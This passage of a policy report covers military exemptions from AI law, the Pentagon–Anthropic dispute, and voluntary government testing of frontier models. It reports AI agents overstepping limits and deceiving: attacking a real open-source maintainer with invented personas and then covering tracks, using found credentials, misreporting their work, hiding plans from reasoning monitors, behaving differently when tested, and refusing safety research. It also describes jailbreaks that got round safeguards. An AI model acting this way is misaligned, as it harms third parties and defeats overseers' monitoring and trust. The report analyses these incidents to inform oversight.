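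Woodward and Rogoyski prefer running leading foreign models on local machines, which they think is a more realistic defence against a foreign kill switch than building a British rival. The hospital would get the best model without the remote off switch. But the developer would have to let the model's weights, its most valuable file, leave its buildings, and a thief could then try to steal them from the hospital's partner, such as a data centre in Leeds, instead of a laboratory in San Francisco. Few developers would agree to this without strict security. The US government might also treat the transfer of weights as an export, and it would have a much stronger legal argument than it had for remote use.

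A state that owns its model also has to test it. American companies spend heavily on testing before AISI or CAISI sees a model, and a state that funds a national developer must pay for that first round as well as the independent check. Officials who have spent years and a large budget on a national model won't welcome a finding that it helps beginners make poisons. Having an allied institute test it too would partly address this, and the international network makes that easier. If the state publishes the weights, as the Turing Institute's proposal would imply, testers have to find the serious faults before release.

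States that own their AI and states that rent it both have to defend the computers around the model. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-assisted campaigns documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They argue that a pound spent on fixing these weaknesses gives more protection today than a pound spent on training an advanced model. Their claim that AI doesn't yet find new ways into a well-run network seems less certain, given that Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. But those flaws are a reason to patch faster, and a hospital with an unpatched server would still be easy to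 break into even if it used a national model.

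## Military and intelligence uses that AI law exempts

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to want AI that no foreign government can switch off, but AI law applies to them least. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention exempt national security. The United States has no general AI statute, and the president and the defence secretary write most of the rules for military AI. Where no outside law applies, the contract between a government and its supplier matters a great deal, as the US defence department and Anthropic found in 2026.

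### Where the law stops

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, preserves member states' national security powers. It also exempts any AI system that anyone, whether a ministry or a private company, sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption extends to systems not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

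The exemption depends on what the system is for, so a missile manufacturer can't claim it for software that sorts job applicants. While legislators were drafting the Act, ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, complained that it was unclear whether the exemption covered peacekeeping, or military systems that companies built on their own initiative. The final text settles the question about companies, but it still doesn't define defence or national security.

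The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This exemption is broader than the EU's, which requires a system to be used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, because a system can be related to national security and still have other uses. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

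The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has a clause exempting national security work, but that work must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions (European Commission, 2025). Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) nevertheless calls the clause a "blanket exemption", which fairly describes its practical effect. States already had to obey human rights law, and the clause frees them from the convention's own duties, such as assessing risks and giving people a way to complain.

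### One model, two users

Suppose a European company sells a system that finds people and vehicles in drone images. A border agency uses it to spot people crossing at night, and an army uses it to look for targets.

The company must comply with the AI Act because it sells the system for civilian as well as military use. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers this situation. The Act also lists detecting people for border control as a high-risk use, so the company must test the system's accuracy, check its training data, keep records and design it so that staff can overrule it. The border agency must have trained people supervise it. These duties start on 2 December 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from the compliance software company Modulos.

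The army can run the same software with none of these duties. If border guards discover that the system often mistakes a shovel for a rifle, and the fault is serious, their agency must tell the company, which must correct it. But the Act doesn't require soldiers who discover the fault first, on a secret operation, to tell anyone, so the border agency might go on using the faulty version for months.

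The Act doesn't apply to a system that a company built only for the army, unless the army lends it to the border agency, even temporarily. The agency must then make sure that the system complies. An army that adopts a product made for border agencies is still exempt.

The hardest case is a border agency that uses the system to look for suspected terrorists and calls this national security work. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argues that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the AI Act does cover, and that the exemption conflicts with earlier EU case law. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that governments couldn't escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when they ordered telecoms companies to keep customers' data. The court might read the AI Act's exemption just as narrowly, but until it does, the agency first decides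 whether its own work is exempt.

### What governs exempt uses instead

International humanitarian law still applies to armies, which must distinguish civilians from combatants whatever software they use. Most of the detailed rules are internal policies. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and Britain's defence ministry issued its own directive, JSP 936, in 2024. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them, but the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

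These policies apply to companies through procurement. An army can put a testing standard into a contract and refuse to pay if the product doesn't meet it. But the minister who issues a policy can rewrite it, and an injured civilian usually can't enforce it.

Intelligence agencies face more outside oversight. In Britain, an agency that wants to intercept communications normally needs a warrant approved by both a minister and a judicial commissioner. A tribunal hears complaints, and a parliamentary committee examines the agencies' work in secret. The European Convention on Human Rights also covers the agencies, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier bulk interception system had violated the right to privacy.

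Intelligence oversight bodies were set up to control the use of powers such as interception, not to assess AI models. A commissioner can decide whether an interception is necessary without knowing how often the software that sorts the messages flags the wrong person. Oversight bodies could ask for error rates and test results, but they would need technical staff to interpret them.

### The American rules in late 2026

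President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June, replacing President Biden's 2024 memorandum. It directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that companies must also be unable to disable or materially change a system in use without the government's approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) adds that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy.

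| Document | What it does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, Biden's 2024 memorandum | Set the previous rules on AI in national security | Replaced on 5 June |
| NSPM-11 | Speeds up adoption, bars suppliers' "kill switches" and makes commanders accountable for AI | In force |
| Defence secretary's AI strategy, 9 January 2026 | Requires "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts | In force |
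| Directive 3000.09 | Sets design and review rules for autonomous weapons | Revision due by 3 September; none appears to be public |

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum sets a precise standard. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must build their own ways to test them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts this administration will respect the limits. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

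The memorandum forbids unlawful domestic surveillance but, as Nguyen points out, doesn't settle whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what is unlawful. He wants Congress to write the prohibition into law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

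The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

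Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products but gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on civilian work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. He objected to autonomous weapons on practical grounds, because Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task in which an error could kill the wrong people. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

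Hegseth argued that the military must have "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, and that Anthropic was trying to seize "veto power" over its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. His account helps explain the worry, because few commanders would accept having to make such a call during a battle.

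Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The department later backed away from this claim. According to unrebutted evidence, Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once it is on the military's systems. It can only supply a new version, which the department tests before use. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

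Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She struck down the designation under one of the laws, the government-wide ban, and the order to contractors. She also said the department could choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), voting two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under the other law. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, that these had stopped government users from completing tasks, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in an overseas operation. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract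 term, not for its opinions.

Both courts considered much the same events but weighed them differently. Judge Lin found that the refusals at one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from its use of the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system.

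Supporters of the department say Judge Lin underestimated the military's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that suppliers create operational uncertainty when they reserve control over lawful military uses. Critics of the Washington ruling worry about how a government could use it against other companies. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of bad motive.

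Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department's exclusion of Claude stands, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

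The legal fight is over how far a government may punish a supplier for refusing its terms. Neither court held that Anthropic could force its own terms on the military. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so the Pentagon could use competition to get the terms it wanted. Even so, the Pentagon needed months to replace Claude. A smaller country with one suitable supplier and no power to direct American industry would probably have to accept the company's limits or do without the model.

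### Should these uses be exempt?

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for an exemption, because a public description of what a targeting system can recognise would help an enemy hide from it. Secrecy only rules out publication, so inspectors with security clearance could still examine the system and report to a committee that meets in private, as they already do for some intelligence powers.

Armies also need to move quickly. If an enemy starts jamming a drone, engineers may have to change its software within days, and a long approval process could cost lives. Legislators can allow for this without exempting the drone permanently. In urgent cases, the AI Act lets police start using a high-risk system before getting authorisation, as long as they apply for authorisation promptly.

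The EU's legal reason for the exemption is harder to rebut. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State", as EU Monitor notes, so EU legislators have little authority to regulate it. But this doesn't explain why national parliaments, which do have the authority, have mostly left the subject to defence ministries.

Opponents of exemptions object that the uses most likely to kill or imprison someone get the least outside scrutiny. Defence officials can reply that an army has a strong reason to test its weapons carefully, because a faulty one may hit its own soldiers. This argument is good for battlefield accuracy but weaker for surveillance, because an agency doesn't depend on the people it wrongly singles out, and secrecy may prevent them from ever finding out.

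An "any lawful use" clause protects people only as well as the law does. Suppose an agency may lawfully collect records on a million people. If an analyst needs ten minutes to study each person's records, the work takes about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for over 90 people. Few agencies would spend that much time on people they had no reason to suspect. A model could do it in days under the same law. In a brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion* (2026), the ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups supporting Anthropic in court, argue that American law doesn't adequately limit AI surveillance. Companies' contract terms can fill some of this gap, but they are a poor substitute for legislation because a company can change them and a government can switch suppliers.

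### When the state builds its own model

A government that builds its own military model won't have a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because there is no company to refuse. It can decide how the model behaves and keep it running as long as it likes. But it also loses a check on how the model is used. The public learned which uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open largely because Anthropic objected to them. A civil servant with the same objection would have a harder time raising it, especially if the project was secret.

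A government that built its own model for defence would be developer, customer and overseer at once. In the EU, the AI Act would not cover a model that a government built and used only for defence, even during training. If hospitals used the same model, their systems would be subject to the Act, so officials might prefer to keep a separate military version. Britain has no equivalent law, so internal policy would matter more there. AISI could test the model, but the institute is part of the department that leads on AI strategy.

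The US Congress dealt with a similar conflict in conventional weapons in 1983, when it created an office inside the Pentagon to oversee realistic tests of major weapons and required its director to report to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. A national AI programme could copy this by having its testers report to a parliamentary committee and requiring managers to give written reasons for overruling them. The testers would also need a protected budget. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon office's staff by about half.

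## Whether voluntary testing changes what companies release

AISI and CAISI lack the legal backing of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, whose head reports to Congress by law, so when they find a fault in a model they have to persuade the developer to act. They have persuaded companies to strengthen safeguards several times, but there appears to be no public case in which a voluntary test by either body led a company to delay or cancel a release. Supporters of voluntary testing can accept that because they expect cooperation to remove most faults before launch, while supporters of legislation worry that a company will insist on launching a model despite a known fault.

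### Faults found and repaired

The best evidence comes from the companies. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in autumn 2025 on their voluntary work with both institutes. They described specific faults and fixes, which the table lists alongside other tests with published details.

| Model and release date | Who tested it before release | What testers found | What the developer changed |
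|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version), October 2024 | The British and American institutes | Publicly known jailbreaks got round most of the safeguards tested | The institutes' report describes no change |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, May and August 2025 | AISI and CAISI | Several ways round the safeguards | Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | AISI; CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent | More than a dozen weaknesses in biological safeguards; after launch, two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses, and both flaws within a working day |
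| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | No confirmed sabotage, but frequent refusals to help with safety research | No change described |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | AISI, the US government and private testers | Mostly unpublished | Mostly unpublished |

Anthropic's redesign is the best result for voluntary testing. The company let both institutes attack early versions of its safeguards, and its engineers responded to one finding by rebuilding part of the system instead of fixing a single vulnerability. The ChatGPT Agent case is more mixed. CAISI's staff learned how the product worked through early access, but they found the two flaws only when customers were already using it. Companies choose which cases to describe, so these examples probably make both the developers and the testers look better than a full record would.

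Most of the other results are secret. AISI has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" in tests before release, according to an annual report by its former department that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. But the public can't tell how many of the vulnerabilities were serious, how many the developers fixed before launch, or how often a company released a model with a weakness it knew about.

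AISI's tests of safeguards provide some indirect evidence. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's testers got past the protections of every system they tried, but took several hours to find a universal jailbreak on newer models and only minutes on older ones. AISI's reports to developers presumably contributed to the improvement, but companies also had their own reasons to improve, including avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. AISI also found that protection varied widely between systems. It could estimate how much of the improvement came from its own work by comparing the companies it works with closely against the others.

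Developers have released some important models with little outside testing, or none that they would describe. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Kimi K3 also reached customers before AISI and CAISI had assessed it. But Z.ai's delay to GLM-5.3 suggests that companies sometimes hold models back without an agreement with either institute.

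Heavy testing can also miss a problem. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Amazon's researchers had already found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, within two days of its launch.

A bad result also doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI evaluation in which the model tried to attack simulated maintainers, the people who approve changes to publicly shared code. OpenAI has sold GPT-6 Astra since 3 September, with a monitoring system that watches for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the company's stricter internal controls to the Hugging Face incident, in which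 its models broke into outside systems during a test, and to its judgement that the new model might be dangerously good at hacking. That incident and OpenAI's own policy therefore seem to have shaped the release more than AISI did.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, although no regulator had ordered it to. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model could do more work unaided than its predecessor but was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools when this might have been unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

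This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch when its own researchers object. It is weaker evidence that voluntary government testing changes what companies release, because the objection came from inside OpenAI.

OpenAI was also under a lot of pressure. Beaumont reports that it had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation. News of the cancellation came the day before companies signed the White House accord, and three months after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. A supporter of legislation could reasonably say that fear of the government contributed to the decision. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since businesses don't want an agent that misreports its own work. We can't tell from the public evidence how much each motive mattered.

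The decision may also have set the company back less than the headlines implied. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), so customers waited only about a month beyond the planned launch for a newer model. Zeff calls the cancellation "a rare case", and it doesn't show what a company would do if withholding a model meant falling a year behind a competitor.

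### Models that stay inside the company

A company that cancels a release can still use the model internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than those on sale, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

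Testing tied to release may never reach a model that a company keeps internal. A company could use such a model to write software and help design the model's successor, and sell customers only the results. The model would have no launch date, so nothing would prompt the company to contact AISI. Yet the model may have access to the company's code, its computers and the weights of other models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the start of training on a recent model to improve security.

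Internal use can reveal behaviour that a short test misses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before deploying Mythos Preview more widely inside the company as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but shouldn't be the main means of control.

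Some arithmetic shows why a short test is likely to miss rare behaviour. Socket reports that OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 simulated internal tasks and recorded 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, about one for every 1,600 tasks. In one case the model used a credential it had found to read workplace messages. If each task carries the same risk, a tester who runs *n* similar tasks has this chance of seeing at least one flag:

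1 − (1 − 34/54,218)ⁿ

With 100 tasks the chance is about 6%, and the tester would need around 4,800 to reach 95%. An outside institute could run that many, but not easily in the few days before a launch.

OpenAI now does some of this work itself. A new model has to pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and at first only some of them can. Monitors call in a person who can stop the work. In August OpenAI said it was pausing internal uses of GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. These controls are useful, and no law required them, but the company sets the pass mark and can lower it. Its monitors also rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the previous model to reveal incriminating plans in that reasoning.

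UK AISI has begun to study companies' internal use of their models. It tested three Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.5, as coding assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It calls such tests "nascent" because showing what a model would do is much harder than showing what it can do. The tests also depend on the company providing the model. The Commons committee lists weak controls on internal use among the gaps in British law, and that gap is becoming more serious as companies use unreleased models more.

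### Can AISI afford to offend companies?

AISI needs developers to keep giving it models, while the British government wants the same companies to invest in the country. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in The House magazine, Taylor (2026) asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose. Taylor credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

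The AI Security Institute (AISI) defends its cooperation with developers as serving the public. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this work, helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers make their systems more secure. These purposes are usually compatible, since a developer wants to hear about a weakness before criminals find it. They conflict when AISI thinks a model isn't ready and the developer has already scheduled its launch.

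The government's published agreements make the conflict harder to avoid. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered possible investment in British data centres and the use of AI in public services, as well as closer work with AISI. An official negotiating over a data centre would therefore have a reason to hope that AISI's next report was mild. The government announced a similar memorandum with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute. Both agreements are voluntary, and the detailed terms of access, including who may publish what, appear mostly secret.

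People also move between the testers and the companies. AISI recruited its research director, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic, and Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a committee chair's letter of 4 September, raises a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, who chairs the state research agency ARIA and has a role at Anthropic.

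None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding. AISI could hardly test frontier models without hiring people who have built them, so banning such moves would probably make its work worse. The government could publish staff members' financial interests and require a waiting period before senior testers join a company they have tested.

AISI has published results that companies are unlikely to have welcomed. It said that it could get round every system's safeguards, and in August 2026 it named the Anthropic and OpenAI models that had misbehaved in one of its tests. That counts against the idea that it hides bad news. But a tester could protect its access without lying, either by leaving out a company's name, as AISI does in much of its work on trends, or by keeping a warning private until after the launch.

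Parliament is the obvious body to check whether AISI is holding back, but it has had trouble getting the institute's attention. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one in July. AISI did give evidence on 13 October. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session in which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees spoke first, followed by four companies and then AISI and government officials. A committee that could also see the test results in private would be much better placed to judge whether AISI was holding back.

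### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI itself caused an incident while testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off so that the test could measure what the models were capable of. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the incident.

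On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had started on 25 July.

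AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often either model misbehaves, because some agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online.

The institute admitted several mistakes. Some instructions misled the agent into thinking the task had no legitimate solution, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents what they could do on the internet. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

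According to OpenAI (2026), AISI told the company about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. AISI published its account the next day. Six days was a long wait for a developer that might have had other tests running under similar conditions, though AISI was fast and unusually frank for a public body describing its own failure. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

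Anthropic took a harsher view of the incident as it learned more. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. By October, it was calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

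AISI's follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes it hard to blame the incident on the model thinking it was in a game. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't think they are being tested.

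AISI had access to Mythos 5 before Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in June, but AISI first saw this behaviour in late July. Voluntary testing did uncover a serious problem and may have helped Anthropic improve later models, but AISI found the problem too late to affect the first release, seven weeks earlier.

Private testers made similar mistakes. OpenAI reports that the security firm Irregular accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. The invented name of a target matched that of a real website, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment, so a fault at one testing firm can affect several developers.

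Giving testers access to a model is a security risk. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes research by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, based on three workshops with 39 experts. The research found no standard procedure for ending a tester's access, so people may be able to keep using a model after they no longer need it.

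### What the minister told Parliament

On 7 September, Narayan, the AI minister, reported to Parliament on the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Agents had got round technical controls and reached real systems, and in one case hundreds of them had coordinated for several days (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). All the incidents arose in testing or development, some in badly configured environments or with safeguards deliberately reduced.

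Narayan said that existing security practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This was reassuring about the technology but awkward for AISI, which had not followed practices the NCSC already recommended. He added that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards, so a company could comply with the rules and still be breached during another organisation's test.

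The government responded mainly with money and guidance. It committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. The NCSC had published advice on using agents securely in August, and AISI was restricting internet access in its tests and adding live monitoring. Narayan announced no new duty for developers. In August he had defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a letter to the Commons committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) still kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

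A law that only required tests before release might not have prevented these incidents either. The law would have needed to cover how developers and testers contain models while working on them, and this is where the EU's rules are least certain.

### The data that would settle the question

AISI could publish a short record of each test, perhaps six months after the model's launch. It would show when the company's staff began using the model and when AISI and the public got access. It would also give the number of serious faults AISI reported, the number the developer fixed before launch, and any change to the launch date. If companies objected to being named, a parliamentary committee could see the names in private.

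These records would show whether companies fixed faults, but not whether they would have fixed them without AISI's reports. AISI could test this by reporting a random half of the minor faults it finds immediately and the rest two weeks later. If companies found most of the delayed faults on their own, AISI's tests would be adding less than they seem to. AISI should never delay reporting a serious fault for an experiment.

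The most important figure is how often companies have released a model after AISI warned them not to. Even if companies had followed every warning, it would take many warnings to show that they rarely refuse. If they had followed all of five warnings, the true rate of refusal could still be as high as 45%, at a 95% confidence level. If they had followed all of 30, it could still be nearly 10%. A single release despite a warning about, say, nerve agents would show that voluntary compliance can fail in the most dangerous cases.

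## What security oversight costs innovation

When a company holds back a model because a tester has found a fault, its customers wait longer for a product that might have helped them. Ministers who want growth worry about that delay, the cost of compliance, and developers launching elsewhere. Researchers have tried to estimate all three, but most of their figures are for rules on product safety, privacy or competition, which have little to do with national security.

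### The case for growth and the reply to it

Matt Clifford set out Britain's growth case in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which he wrote for the government in January 2025. He argued that Britain should adopt AI quickly across the economy and keep its light regulation, which he saw as an advantage. He wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had helped AI-driven growth. He also recommended expanding AISI's research, so he did not see testing as an obstacle.

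Hazell reports that in June 2026 Oliver Ilott, then the senior civil servant for AI at DSIT, said he wanted Britain to be the easiest country to deploy overseas models in. This makes commercial sense for a market that developers can leave until last. But the easier it is to deploy foreign models, the more British services will depend on them. Ilott was speaking in the same week that the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide.

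The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 has three parts, on speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in diplomacy and security. The Institute for Security and Technology supported much of the plan in its *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) but found a tension in the first part. The administration wanted both to protect American AI from theft and to encourage open-weight models, which Chinese laboratories can download for free.

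The American plan also partly answers the growth case. It lists distrust of AI and a lack of clear standards for managing risk among the reasons that large organisations are slow to adopt AI. If that is right, some oversight should speed up adoption, because a buyer who can't judge a product may trust someone who has tested it.

According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, some federal agencies have delayed or abandoned plans to use AI agents because they have no authoritative guidance on using them securely. The institute usually favours deregulation, so it has little reason to exaggerate the need for guidance. CAISI has also reported that security concerns about agents "hinder adoption today". The institute wants NIST to write lighter guidance for office work and stricter guidance for defence and intelligence.

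Surveys are weaker evidence. In autumn 2024, the network equipment company Cisco surveyed over 2,600 security and privacy professionals in 12 countries, and 90% thought strong privacy laws make customers more comfortable sharing data with AI applications. The respondents were guessing what customers think, and their answers don't show that a government security test persuades anyone to buy a model. CAISI could find out whether it does by publishing assessments of some products on the federal government's shared AI service before others, then comparing how quickly agencies adopt each group.

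### How a 17% estimate became €30 billion

The most quoted estimate of the cost of the EU's AI Act is that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, produced the estimate with two partners for the European Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that 17% is an upper limit. That figure applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets a university place, and only if the company does none of the required work already. A company that already checks its product's accuracy would pay less.

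The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the 17% figure to claim that the law would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS thinks the Center reached this total by applying the 17% to all European AI investment. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which would reduce the total to about €3 billion. Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the economy was exposed. Using 35% would give about €10.5 billion, but that share includes whole sectors, while the Act covers particular uses within them, so a school's timetabling software, for example, isn't high-risk just because it is used in education.

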